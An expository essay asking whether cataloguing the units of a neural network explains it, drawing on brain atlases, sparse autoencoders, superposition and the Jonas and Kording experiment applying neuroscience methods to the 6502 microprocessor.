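# Does Cataloguing the Units of a Neural Network Explain It? Lessons from Brain Atlases

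## What a catalogue of units is, and what it would mean to understand the system

A catalogue of units is meant to list and describe every part of a system. A unit is whatever has its own entry. In a brain, that may be an area, a type of cell or a single neuron. In a computer chip, it may be a transistor. In an artificial neural network, the kind of program behind chatbots and image recognition, it may be a neuron or a pattern across many neurons. Neuroscientists have compiled such catalogues for more than a century. AI researchers began doing the same in earnest around 2020, borrowing methods and vocabulary from neuroscience. In both fields, it is an open question how well someone with a complete catalogue would understand how the system produces its behaviour.

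### What neuroscientists list

An atlas is a catalogue that also gives locations. The classic example is Korbinian Brodmann's 1909 map of the human cerebral cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain. Brodmann examined stained slices under a microscope, drew a border wherever the layering of the cells changed, and numbered the areas. Neuroscientists still use his numbers. Area 17, for example, is where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex. Because he drew the borders from the tissue's appearance, researchers had to learn what each area does largely from other work, such as studies of injured patients and electrical recordings.

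A cell-type catalogue sorts neurons into groups by gene activity, shape, connections or electrical behaviour. In 2023 a team led by the Allen Institute published one for the whole mouse brain. They measured gene activity in about four million single cells and sorted them into more than 5,000 groups.

A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system, or part of one, and the connections between them. The first connectome of a whole animal, published in 1986, covers the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. Biologists cut the worm into very thin slices, photographed them with an electron microscope and followed each nerve fibre from slice to slice.

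### Why single artificial neurons make poor entries

An artificial neural network passes numbers through a series of layers. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the layer before by its weights, adds the products and, in a common design, turns a negative total into zero (the ReLU function). The result is the neuron's activation. A layer's activations, listed in order, form a vector x, so a layer of 512 neurons gives 512 numbers for each input. Training sets the weights automatically, so nobody knows in advance what a given neuron is for.

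The obvious catalogue has one entry per neuron, and neurons are far easier to study in an artificial network than in a brain. *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, notes that researchers can record every neuron at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and try any input they like. Switching a unit off to see what changes is called ablation, or in biology, a lesion or silencing. Studying individual neurons is sometimes informative. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, and found a family of neurons that fire for curves. Each has its own tuning, meaning how strongly it responds to different values of a stimulus, here the orientation of the curve. When the researchers slowly rotated an image, one curve neuron stopped firing and the next in the family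 started.

The same network has a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The pictures that Olah and colleagues generated to activate it contain distinct whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets, so it does not seem to be responding to some subtle quality that cats and cars share. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests, the messages a browser sends to a website. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. According to several experiments, brains have them too. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites these experiments as evidence against the old doctrine that the single neuron is the functional unit of the nervous system.

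This is a serious problem for anyone cataloguing neurons. Olah and colleagues note that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single connection amounts to 25 connections that can't be considered separately.

### Superposition

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so features have to share neurons. A feature here is a direction in the network's internal activity (a weighted combination of its neurons' activity) that researchers take to represent one property of the input or output.

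*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates the idea with three colours in two dimensions. Red, green and blue are arrows of length 1, set 120 degrees apart in a plane. The red reading of an activation is its projection onto the red arrow, with any negative result counted as zero, and the other colours are read the same way. If only red is present, the red reading is 1, while green and blue each give cos 120° = −0.5, which counts as zero. Two numbers are therefore enough to represent any one of the three colours without error. If red and green are both present, each lowers the other's reading by 0.5, so both read 0.5 instead of 1. This error is called interference, and it does little harm as long as the colours seldom occur together. Because there are three colours but only two axes, one per neuron, at least one neuron must help represent more than one colour, and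 it will look polysemantic to anyone who studies it alone.

Training can produce arrangements of this kind by itself. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were present all the time, the network kept the two most important, at right angles to each other, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs of opposites. At 90%, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles to each other, but the number that can be *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n.

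It is less certain how much of this carries over to large networks. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear what to generalise from their toy networks, and three years later Sharkey and colleagues still could not say whether the hypothesis is fundamentally true or only useful. Neurons can also become polysemantic for reasons other than crowding. Bricken and colleagues describe a network with a single on/off neuron and four equally common features. Exactly one feature is present at a time, and each is followed by a different word. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction error (cross-entropy) is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for two, the error is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours a neuron that fires for two features, even though no superposition is involved.

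### How a sparse autoencoder makes a list of features

If features are directions that do not line up with neurons, a cataloguer needs some way to find the directions. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, small network that rewrites the activations of the first as a sum of a few features from a long list. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, and Bricken and colleagues both applied it to language models. It has two steps:

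f = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

In the first, the encoder turns the activation vector x into a longer vector f, with one number for each feature: zero if the feature is absent, and larger the more strongly it is present. In the second, the decoder tries to rebuild x from f. Each column of the matrix W_d is the direction of one feature, so the rebuilt vector x̂ is a sum of those directions, each weighted by its entry in f, plus a constant b_d. (Bricken and colleagues subtract b_d from x before encoding, which comes to the same formula with a different b_e.) Training then adjusts all the weights to make this quantity small:

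‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activity of the features. The researchers choose λ to set the penalty's weight. The penalty is essential because countless mixtures of the 4,096 directions would rebuild the 512 numbers perfectly, and most of them are meaningless. It pushes training towards mixtures that use only a few features at a time. If the network stores sparse features in superposition, those are the mixtures a cataloguer wants.

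The figures 512 and 4,096 are for the dictionary that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely. A dictionary is the full list of features one SAE has learned. They trained this one on eight billion activation vectors from one layer of a small language model. Because nothing in the formula fixes how long the list should be, they also trained dictionaries of other sizes on the same layer, from 512 features up to 131,072. The lack of a fixed length is one reason researchers dispute where one unit ends and the next begins. The SAE doesn't describe its features in words. A person or another language model reads the passages on which a feature is most active and writes a description, and these descriptions turn the list into a catalogue. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. According to a note by the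 programmer Simon Willison, also titled *Scaling Monosemanticity*, they extracted millions of features, with entries as specific as sycophantic praise and, separately, sarcastic praise.

### The hope behind the lists

*Zoom In* gives the clearest reason for cataloguing a network's units. It proposed spending "thousands of hours tracing through every neuron and its connections", and took as its model the microscope, which revealed cells to biologists and led to a new science. Olah and colleagues made three claims. The first is that features are the fundamental units of neural networks. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, sets of units that jointly carry out a computation, and that researchers can read this computation off the weights. The third is that similar features and circuits form in different networks, so there might one day be a "periodic table of visual features".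 They called all three claims speculative, and noted that Theodor Schwann also made three claims about cells in 1839, the last of which was badly wrong.

They supported the claim about circuits with examples. One neuron in InceptionV1 detects cars by combining window detectors at the top of its field of view with wheel detectors at the bottom. Another group of neurons detects dog heads through two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. The pathways inhibit each other, and later neurons respond to heads facing either way. By their own account, they had only anecdotal evidence that features recur across networks.

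The corresponding hope in neuroscience is that the field mainly lacks data, and that big enough datasets, properly analysed, will lead to fundamental insight. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) describe this belief as popular among their colleagues but do not share it. *Trading places*, an essay in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, describes the AI work as a sort of connectomics for artificial systems.

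Starting this way has merit because a claim about a small circuit is specific enough to be proved wrong, and most claims about a whole network are not. But Olah and colleagues conceded that claims about circuits are much smaller in scope than claims about what a model does. In 2020 they expected that, with enough effort, the large claims would break down into small ones. The case for cataloguing as a route to explanation depends heavily on that expectation.

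### Fixing a radio, replacing a part, stating a procedure

Whether the hope is sound depends on what counts as understanding. The best-known test comes from *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (Lazebnik, 2002). Yuri Lazebnik, a cell biologist, studied apoptosis, the process by which cells kill themselves. The field was producing about 10,000 papers a year, and he had the impression that everyone understood apoptosis less as the facts piled up. So he imagined applying his colleagues' methods to something engineers do understand, a broken transistor radio with about a hundred components.

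His biologists know only that the box should play music. They buy many working radios, open them and sort the parts into families by colour, shape and size. They remove parts one at a time, or shoot the radios with metal particles, and record which damage stops the sound. One laboratory announces the Most Important Component. A rival laboratory finds that some radios need a different part instead, which it calls the Really Important Component. The two laboratories argue until somebody discovers the switch between the two components. The biologists eventually catalogue every component, every connection and the effect of every removal.

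The biologists can now repair some faults in the broken radio but not others. If a part that is red in working radios is black and smells of burnt paint, they can replace it, and the music will probably return. If several adjustable parts are out of tune, the biologists can't fix the radio, because a part with the wrong setting looks the same and has the same connections as one with the right setting. A trained repairman could fix it, and Lazebnik puts this down to language. An engineer's diagram gives the capacity of a capacitor and leaves out its colour. Its standard symbols let an engineer spot an amplifier in a device he has never seen, and its quantities let him calculate.

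The engineer's diagram in the radio story is itself a list of parts and connections, but it records different information about each part than the biologists' list does. So the story is not quite a joke against parts lists, though people often tell it as one. Lazebnik mentions in a figure caption that the diagram for his own radio was lost, which partly explains why the radio stayed broken.

Jonas and Kording add a related standard to his, under which someone understands a brain region when they can describe its inputs, its outputs and the transformation between them so exactly that an entirely synthetic part could replace it. Olah and colleagues did something like this for the curve neurons. They set the weights of a replacement circuit by hand, following their own account of how curve detection works, and its responses closely resembled those of the original. Setting the weights by hand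 matters because an engineer could also train a second network to copy the first one's outputs, which would produce a good replacement without explaining how the original works.

David Marr, a vision scientist at MIT, distinguished three levels at which to analyse any system that processes information: the problem it solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. (An earlier version, in Marr and Poggio's *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, had four levels, described in the abstract as "nearly independent".) Addition shows why each level needs its own explanation. A person who adds two large numbers works digit by digit and carries. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network, similar in design to a language model, that learned addition on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. It used a Fourier transform, a technique from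 the mathematics of waves. Someone who knew only that both get the sums right could not tell that their procedures differ. A brain atlas or a connectome mainly describes the physical parts. A dictionary of labelled features is more ambitious, since each label is a guess at a quantity that the procedure uses.

### Four tests

These standards, together with the aims that AI researchers have set themselves, give four tests for any claim to have explained a system.

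1. Predict its behaviour on new inputs. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decisions partly in these terms: one can use knowledge of the mechanism (the parts, what each does and how their organisation produces the behaviour) to predict what the network will do, even on arbitrary inputs. The prediction has to come from the account. A second, identical radio predicts the first one perfectly and explains nothing.

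2. Predict the effect of an intervention before making it. Anyone who understands a circuit, Olah and colleagues write, should be able to tell what will change if someone edits the weights.

3. Repair a fault, or replace a part with one built from the description. This is Lazebnik's test, with the synthetic part added.

4. State the procedure, step by step, in terms that someone else could follow and carry out on other hardware. This is Marr's middle question.

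An explanation can easily pass the prediction test and fail the intervention test, though the two can look alike. In an example from The Transmitter, the drug L-DOPA relieves the symptoms of Parkinson's disease by raising dopamine, and it can also cause headaches. A statistical model could use the side effects to predict which patients will improve, but treating the headaches would not change the improvement. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make the same point about chatbots, arguing that evidence of correlation does not justify a claim about intervention. Activations in some layer may predict very well whether a model will refuse a request, but if something earlier in the network drives both the activations and the refusal, changing the activations would not affect the refusal.

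Repair is weaker evidence of understanding than it looks, because a person can replace the burnt component by matching colours. The procedure test is harder to judge than the others. The system itself shows whether a prediction, intervention or repair succeeded, but a stated procedure can sound right, fit the data and still be wrong. To be sure of catching the error, a referee needs ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of how the system works. Nobody has that for a brain, so Jonas and Kording tried the methods of neuroscience on an early microprocessor, whose workings are taught to undergraduates.

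## The microprocessor experiment

Jonas and Kording chose the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. A nearly identical chip ran Atari's early games console. A team called Visual6502 had already mapped the wiring. They removed the casing with hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon through microscopes and traced its layers, partly with software and partly by hand. This gave them a netlist, the chip's equivalent of a connectome, which records how 3,510 transistors connect.

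A transistor is a switch with three terminals, and the voltage on one of them controls whether current flows between the other two. Because this rule is simple and never varies, the netlist is enough to simulate the chip exactly, including the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording ran the simulation with three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) and treated each game as one behaviour of an animal. The simulation produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second.

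Jonas writes in *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation* that neuroscientists can't test their analysis methods without the right data, and can't tell whether the data will be useful without methods they trust. This difficulty led to the experiment on the 6502 microprocessor, which let the researchers have all the data at once and compare each method's answer with the truth.

### The answer the methods should have reached

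The processor runs a game by repeating a short cycle a very large number of times. In each cycle, it fetches an instruction from memory, and a part called the decoder turns the instruction into electrical signals that switch other parts on or off. The instruction might be to add the contents of two registers, which are small stores that each hold one byte (eight binary digits). The decoder then enables the arithmetic logic unit, which adds the two bytes and stores the answer. The next instruction might copy that answer to memory.

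Each part can be explained by the smaller parts it is made of. The arithmetic unit contains an adder for whole bytes, built largely from adders for single binary digits. A one-digit adder works the way people add on paper. Given 1 and 1, it outputs 0 and carries 1 to the next column. It is made of logic gates, such as the NAND gate, whose output is 0 only when both its inputs are 1. A NAND gate is made of a few transistors.

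An engineer can trace a calculation from the game down to the silicon, but can also ignore the transistors and describe only registers and adders. Jonas and Kording point out that the standard account mostly uses the second kind of description. None of the thousands of entries in the netlist is an adder.

### Sorting the transistors by their connections

In 2015, Jonas and Kording published a method for sorting neurons into cell types by their connections. They later applied it to the part of the chip that holds three registers, called X, Y and S. The groups it produced make sense to an engineer. One contains transistors that are controlled by the chip's clock and hold a digital value from one moment to the next. Two others contain mostly inverters, which turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. Another controls the movement of data between the registers and the data bus, a shared set of wires.

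The chip has only one physical type of transistor, and these groups reflect where each transistor sits in the circuit. In a brain, they would be taken for cell types. The groups are still informative, because knowing that a transistor belongs to an inverter is a step towards finding the gates. But the method does not label the groups, and Jonas and Kording could say what each one was for because they already knew how the chip worked.

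### Breaking one transistor at a time

The lesions gave the experiment's most famous result. Jonas and Kording forced each transistor permanently on, one at a time, and checked whether each game still got as far as drawing its first frame. For 1,565 transistors, this made no difference. For 1,560, it stopped all three games. Another 200 were necessary for two of the games, and 186 for only one. (These numbers add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has, so at least one of the published counts is slightly off.)

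The 6502 went on sale in 1975 and Donkey Kong came out in 1981, so none of the 186 transistors can be specialised for the game. But a neuroscientist who found such a pattern in a brain might well report that some of the units were. The chip's transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that any program may use. Presumably the games differ in which operations they need before the first frame appears. Jonas and Kording did not expect the pattern to carry over to other games.

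Jonas and Kording also considered larger lesions. Destroying the console's whole graphics chip would stop the picture, and an experimenter could correctly conclude that the chip handles graphics. They don't count this as understanding, because the experimenter would learn where the graphics are produced but not how.

### Tuning to brightness

To measure tuning, they treated each switch from off to on as a spike, the brief electrical pulse by which most neurons signal. They plotted each transistor's spike rate against the brightness of the pixel the game had most recently drawn. A small number of transistors were strongly tuned. Some responded most to one particular brightness, like many neurons in the visual system, and others had more complicated curves.

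Jonas and Kording show five of these transistors and report that none is directly involved in setting a pixel's brightness. Their best guess is that the screen and the processor's activity both change from one stage of the game to the next, so a transistor's activity can vary with brightness without affecting it. The same could happen in a brain. A neuron may appear tuned to a quantity because it computes that quantity, because it supplies something to the computation, or because it receives the result. Researchers can't tell which from the tuning curve alone.

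### Correlations and rhythms

Two further analyses used the activity of many transistors at once. In the first, Jonas and Kording randomly picked 64 transistors with roughly average activity and recorded which were switching at each moment during the first tenth of a second of Space Invaders. Any two transistors were weakly correlated at most, but the group was strongly coordinated. Shuffling the data greatly changed how often each overall pattern of activity occurred, which would not have happened if the transistors acted independently. Neuroscientists have found the same combination of weak correlations between pairs and strong ones across the group in real neurons, and they often hope it will reveal how neurons interact. The chip produced similar data even though its transistors interact in very simple ways.

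The second analysis imitated the local field potential, an electrical signal that neuroscientists record from many neurons at once. Jonas and Kording averaged the switching within small regions of the chip and smoothed the result over time. Each region had its own rhythms, and overall the signal's strength fell with frequency roughly as a power law, as it does in brains. Some neuroscientists take a power law as a sign that the brain keeps itself near a tipping point between order and disorder, but that is not a plausible explanation for the 6502. The chip's rhythms are by-products of its computation and reveal little about what information goes where.

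### Granger causality

Jonas and Kording next tried to work out which regions influence which. Granger causality is a standard method for this, and it compares two predictions of a signal Y. The first uses only Y's own past:

Y(t) = Σ a_k Y(t − k) + error

The second adds the past of another signal, X:

Y(t) = Σ a′_k Y(t − k) + Σ b_k X(t − k) + error

If the second prediction is clearly better, X is said to Granger-cause Y. The version they used also accounts for the other recorded regions, so that what a third region explains is not attributed to X. Despite its name, the method measures how well one signal helps to predict another. An unrecorded common driver of X and Y can produce the same result as a real influence.

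The results correctly showed that the decoder influences the status bits (single digits that record facts such as whether the last result was zero) and that the registers influence the accumulator, the register that holds the results of arithmetic. But in Pitfall they did not show the accumulator's influence on the other registers. The two parts of the decoder appeared to communicate only in Donkey Kong.

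Someone who had only these results could not tell the correct arrows from the wrong ones. Jonas and Kording also had an advantage over brain researchers, because they already knew the function of each region their simulated recordings came from.

### Finding the clock

The last analysis used every transistor. Jonas and Kording put the activity into a large table X, with one row for each moment and one column for each transistor, and looked for two smaller tables, W and H, whose product comes close to it:

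X ≈ WH, with every number in W and H zero or greater

H contains a few patterns of activity across the transistors, and W gives the strength of each pattern at each moment. This method, non-negative matrix factorisation, rewrites activity as a weighted sum of patterns, as a sparse autoencoder does, but Jonas and Kording used only six patterns for 3,510 transistors.

They compared the six patterns with 25 known signals inside the chip. One pattern followed the clock and another followed the clock's opposite phase, which is a real finding because the 6502 has a two-phase clock. A third followed the read-write signal, which indicates whether the processor is reading from memory or writing to it.

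This analysis came closest to something an engineer would put in a diagram, but it depended heavily on what the researchers already knew. They chose six patterns because that number gave the most interpretable results, and they could name the patterns because they had the 25 signals to compare them with. The named patterns show that the chip keeps time and uses memory, but not what it does with the bytes it reads.

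### What Jonas and Kording did not claim

Jonas and Kording call the netlist, the chip's wiring diagram, the crucial first step towards the simulation and say that their paper would have been impossible without it, though people often cite the experiment as proof that wiring diagrams are worthless. The simulation predicts every frame of every game and the effect of every lesion. It does so by copying the chip, so someone could have a perfect simulation and still have no idea that the chip contains an adder.

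They also warn against generalising from processors to brains, and note that a large mammal's brain is far more specialised by region than the 6502 is. They describe their use of the methods as naive. They conclude only that neuroscientists would not understand a microprocessor "given the approaches they are currently taking", not that it would be impossible.

### Whether a chip is a fair stand-in for a brain

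The most common objection is that brains and chips are too different for the comparison to mean much. Jonas and Kording reply that many of the differences should have made the chip easier to understand. It is small, it has one type of component where a human brain has hundreds of types of neuron, and it does exactly the same thing each time it runs. If a method fails on the chip, they see little reason to trust it on something harder.

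This reply assumes that brains are harder than chips in every respect that matters to the methods. *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, an essay by a neuroscientist, disputes this. Engineers design a computer in layers and keep each layer independent, so that the same chip can run any game and transistor designers needn't think about games. One transistor's activity is therefore unlikely to have much to do with what is on the screen. In brains and artificial neural networks, by contrast, learning gradually adjusts the parts according to how well the whole system performs, and the essay suggests that this ties the parts more closely to the outside world.

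Findings from brains and language models support the essay, and the experiment on the 6502 produced nothing comparable. Researchers have found neurons in the human brain that respond to pictures of one particular person, such as the actress Jennifer Aniston. Neurosurgeons can evoke vivid experiences by applying small currents to the brain, and experimenters have erased specific memories in animals. In language models, researchers have found interpretable units and changed the models' behaviour predictably by adjusting them.

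The microprocessor experiment can't show how often tuning misleads in a brain or a trained network, and it may well exaggerate the frequency. But it does prove that a unit can be strongly tuned to something it has no direct part in. A neuroscientist with only a tuning curve can't rule that out. According to the essay, no one has yet fully explained how a given input leads to a given output in either brains or language models.

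The blog post *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor? Is that a relevant question?* makes the related complaint that the lesion experiment mixed up hardware and software. The 6502 is a machine for running any program, and Donkey Kong is just one of them. Breaking a transistor to see what happens to Donkey Kong is like damaging someone's brain to see whether they can still play Donkey Kong. A fairer test would check the chip's own abilities, such as adding, comparing, and storing and retrieving bytes. The post also points out that damage to a particular part of a brain very often causes a particular loss, as one would expect if much of what the brain does is built into its structure. According to the post, Jonas replied that nobody can be sure the brain lacks a large software layer of its own.

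Brain lesions do not always have such clear effects. In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster describes an experiment by Nikita Vladimirov and colleagues on larval zebrafish. The fish swim to hold their position in a stream, which the researchers simulated by moving stripes beneath them. They recorded nearly every neuron, found small groups whose activity followed the fish's movements, and destroyed some of them with a laser. The effects varied widely. Destroying one area that researchers had thought important for swimming made the fish swim more often. Neurons whose activity follows a behaviour may therefore be unnecessary for it, or may adjust it in some unexpected way.

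The distinction between hardware and software matters even more for artificial networks. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compares a network's weights to a compiled program, the raw instructions a computer runs, and its architecture to the machine that runs them. By this comparison, studying a network is more like studying the code of Donkey Kong than studying the 6502. That answers the complaint about levels, but a complete list still isn't an explanation, because even with every byte of the game's code available, someone has to work out which bytes make the barrels roll.

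Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij, in *Modern Alchemy*, take the objection further than anyone else here. Reverse engineering, they argue, means recovering know-how from something that people made. They discuss the European search for the recipe for Chinese porcelain, which didn't produce the true, hard-paste kind until 1708, and the Soviet bloc's copying of an IBM computer. In their view, neither kind of reverse engineering can make sense of something nobody engineered, such as a mind, and they list Jonas and Kording among the many researchers who treat it as a method for studying one. If they are right, plans to reverse-engineer the brain have a serious problem, but their argument doesn't excuse the methods that fell short on the 6502, because people did engineer that chip.

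*Testing our tools* (2016), a post on a linguistics blog, draws a different lesson from the comparison. Many neuroscientists believe that brains work nothing like digital computers. Yet the recordings from a digital chip looked surprisingly like recordings from brains, so such recordings can't be good evidence for or against that belief. If two systems as different as a 6502 and a brain produce similar data, the data reveal little about how either computes.

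### Naive methods and narrow experiments

Other critics accept the chip as a test but object to how Jonas and Kording carried it out. Jonas and Kording largely agree. They used standard methods that graduate students learn, and thought newer ones might do better, especially methods designed to look for parts within parts. But they thought the most obvious help would have been better theory. If they had known that a processor contains adders, they could have searched for one. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) also says the study lacked a theory of which structures do what.

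This is a fair criticism of the methods, but it does little to defend catalogues. A researcher who looks for an adder has learned elsewhere that adders exist and that machines can represent numbers in binary, because the netlist records neither fact.

The chip also did very little. The simulator ran at about a thousandth of the speed of a real 6502, and nobody had reconstructed the joystick hardware, so the games started up but nobody played them. Jonas and Kording accept that many of the chip's operations never showed up in their recordings. With more varied activity, some of the 186 single-game transistors might no longer have seemed specific to one game, and the factorisation might have found more than a clock. The sorting by connections used no recordings, so it would have come out the same.

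The strongest objection, which Jonas and Kording raise themselves, is that no experiment isolated a single operation. They write that the lesions could have been much more informative if the processor had carried out the same sum at every step, since a broken transistor would have produced a wrong sum instead of a blank screen. They used games because neuroscientists are in a similar position, since it is extremely difficult to find a behaviour that needs only one operation from the brain.

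According to Benster, a more patient experimenter could vary the voltages on one transistor and soon learn how a transistor works, then do the same with a handful of them and find the logic gates. Feeding inputs into a slightly larger circuit and recording the outputs would show that the circuit is an adder. Repeating this for every module and adding the wiring diagram might produce a description that an engineer would accept.

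An adder for two bytes, with a carry coming in, has 17 binary inputs and 131,072 possible input combinations, few enough to try them all. The registers of the whole chip hold more than 50 binary digits, which makes over a million billion combinations, even without counting the memory. So the plan works only if the experimenter can divide the chip into small enough pieces, with the cuts in the right places. A piece that contained half an adder and half a register would give a confusing table. Benster recognizes this difficulty and asks what the brain's modules are and whether the brain has a hierarchy like a processor's.

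*A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021), a response to the microprocessor paper, proposes that someone understands a circuit when they can predict the *smallest* intervention that will change its behaviour in a chosen way. The lesion results fall far short of this standard. They identify 1,560 lesions that stop all three games, but don't show how to make a chosen change, such as having Donkey Kong start with an extra life.

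Researchers who study language models also have a more precise tool than lesioning. In activation patching, they replace the activations at one place in the network, typically with activations from a run on a different input, and check how the output changes. If the model then answers as though it had read the other input, the inserted activations must have carried the relevant difference. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) compares such tools to optogenetics, in which neuroscientists use light to control chosen neurons. Jonas and Kording could have done something similar in their simulation by copying a register's contents from one moment of a game to another, so the limitation was their choice of experiments.

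### Full access

Four years after the microprocessor paper, Chris Olah published *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), which gives six reasons why studying artificial neural networks is easier than studying brains. Nearly all of them also apply to studying the simulated 6502.

| Olah's advantage | In an artificial network | In the simulated 6502 |
|---|---|---|
| Record every unit, for any input | Yes, without noise and as often as needed | Every transistor and wire, but only for three games starting up |
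| Know every connection and its strength | Yes, all the weights | Yes, the netlist and the rule each transistor follows |
| Few distinct units to study | About 1,000 neurons for early vision in InceptionV1, against about 150 million in one human visual area | 3,510 transistors, all of one physical type |
| Build an input that strongly activates a chosen unit | Yes, starting from random noise | Not attempted |
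| Switch off or edit any unit | Yes | Yes |
| Study the same specimen as everyone else | Yes | Yes |

The third advantage is that designers of many image networks force large numbers of neurons to share the same weights, so that a detector for, say, a vertical edge works the same way everywhere in the picture. Someone who understands one copy understands them all. The fourth is the only one that Jonas and Kording lacked altogether. Olah's method starts with a random image and changes it step by step so that a chosen neuron becomes more active. Whatever appears in the final image is there because it raised the neuron's activity, which helps to separate what the neuron detects from what merely tends to occur alongside it. The method needs small changes in the input to produce small changes in the activation, so it can't be used on a transistor that is either on or off.

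Olah writes that with all the weights and the rule for each neuron, researchers have "in principle" everything they need. Jonas and Kording had the equivalent for the 6502 chip. They had the netlist and the rule for a transistor, which together determine everything about the hardware, and they could collect unlimited data without noise. Their analyses still didn't lead them to the registers, the adder or the instruction cycle. Full access to a system therefore isn't enough to understand it, though it helps.

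Olah presents these advantages as things to exploit and never claimed that they were sufficient. One use he describes, reading algorithms directly off the weights, has no counterpart in the microprocessor paper. Jonas and Kording ran statistics on the netlist rather than reading it gate by gate, as an engineer would. An engineer could learn a lot that way, because she has seen many circuits and would recognise a NAND gate or an adder. Nobody designed the parts of a trained network, so there is no textbook of standard parts to recognise. Jonas and Kording noted in 2017 that researchers had made some progress with image networks, but that more complex networks were still completely opaque even though every weight was available.

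The chip was also easier to study because nobody disputes that the transistor is a unit, a difference Olah's list leaves out. Visual6502 could see the transistors under a microscope, and every engineer would have counted the same ones. By contrast, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) points out that the features in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary are not a unique way to divide up a model's activity, so two researchers with full access to the same model can list different parts.

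## Deciding what counts as one unit

Neuroscientists can tell individual neurons apart under a microscope, but most brain catalogues list larger groupings, such as areas or cell types. They have to decide where one grouping ends and the next begins, and AI researchers have to do the same for features. In both fields, the number of units depends partly on what researchers measure and how finely they divide it.

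### Areas of the human cortex

Brodmann drew his borders using one property, the layering of the cells, and numbered his areas up to 52. In 2016 Matthew Glasser and colleagues published a map with 180 areas in each hemisphere, based on MRI scans of 210 healthy young adults. *A Comparison of two Maps of the Human Neocortex* explains that they looked for places where the cortex changes sharply in thickness, connections, function or the amount of myelin, the fatty insulation around nerve fibres.

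*A Domain-General Cognitive Core Defined in Multimodally Parcellated Human Cortex* describes how the team turned these measurements into borders. For each property, they calculated how steeply the group's average changed from one point of the cortex to the next, so abrupt changes showed up as ridges. Where ridges from different properties overlapped, they drew a provisional border by hand and refined it with an algorithm. Neuroanatomists reviewed the areas and compared them with earlier maps. The team also trained a program to find the same areas in individuals and tested it on people outside the training group.

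Earlier researchers had described 83 of the 180 areas, and the other 97 were new. Some areas, such as 1, 2 and 4, keep Brodmann's numbers. A border is better supported when it shows up in several kinds of measurement rather than one, so the 2016 map is an advance on the 1909 map.

Brain mapping has not settled how many areas the cortex has. *Understanding the impact of preprocessing pipelines on neuroimaging cortical surface analyses* compares three commonly used maps, which have 31, 74 and 180 regions per hemisphere. The first two mainly follow the folds of the cortex, so they partly answer a different question. But even a single method can produce maps with different numbers of regions. One map in *Systematic evaluation of fMRI data-processing pipelines for consistent functional connectomics* has versions with 100, 200 and 400 cortical regions, and researchers pick whichever suits their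 study.

### Sorting cells by gene activity

Cell-type catalogues of whole brains now rely largely on gene activity. Nearly all of an animal's cells carry the same genes but differ in which ones they use. A cell makes RNA copies of the genes it is using, so researchers can count the copies and describe the cell as a list of numbers, one for each gene. They group cells with similar lists into clusters, arrange the clusters in a tree by similarity, and cut the tree at one or more heights. Cutting higher gives fewer, broader types.

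Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023), in *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types in the whole mouse brain*, did this for the Allen Institute's atlas. They measured about 7 million cells, roughly 5% of a mouse brain, and kept the 4 million that passed their quality checks. Some of the clusters they discarded were debris, or pairs of cells that the equipment had read as one. To build the tree, they compared several sets of genes and chose transcription factors, which switch other genes on and off, because these best showed how clusters across the whole brain were related. They then adjusted the placement of a small fraction of the clusters. The finished atlas has four levels.

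| Level | Groups in the whole brain | Groups of neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Class | 34 | 29 |
| Subclass | 338 | 315 |
| Supertype | 1,201 | 1,156 |
| Cluster | 5,322 | 5,205 |

One set of cells can give several different counts of types. Suppose five cells differ in the activity of a single gene, with readings of 0, 1, 4, 5 and 12, and a researcher joins cells with adjacent readings whenever the gap between them is within a chosen distance. A distance of 1.5 gives three types: {0, 1}, {4, 5} and {12}. A distance of 3.5 also joins the cells at 1 and 4, which leaves two types, and a distance of 8 leaves only one.

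The data can still support some answers better than others. Any distance between 3 and 7 gives two types, while only a distance between 1 and 3 gives three, so the gap before the last cell is the more robust division. If the readings had been evenly spaced, at 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 12, every distance would give either thirteen types or one, and the researcher would have to choose any other number.

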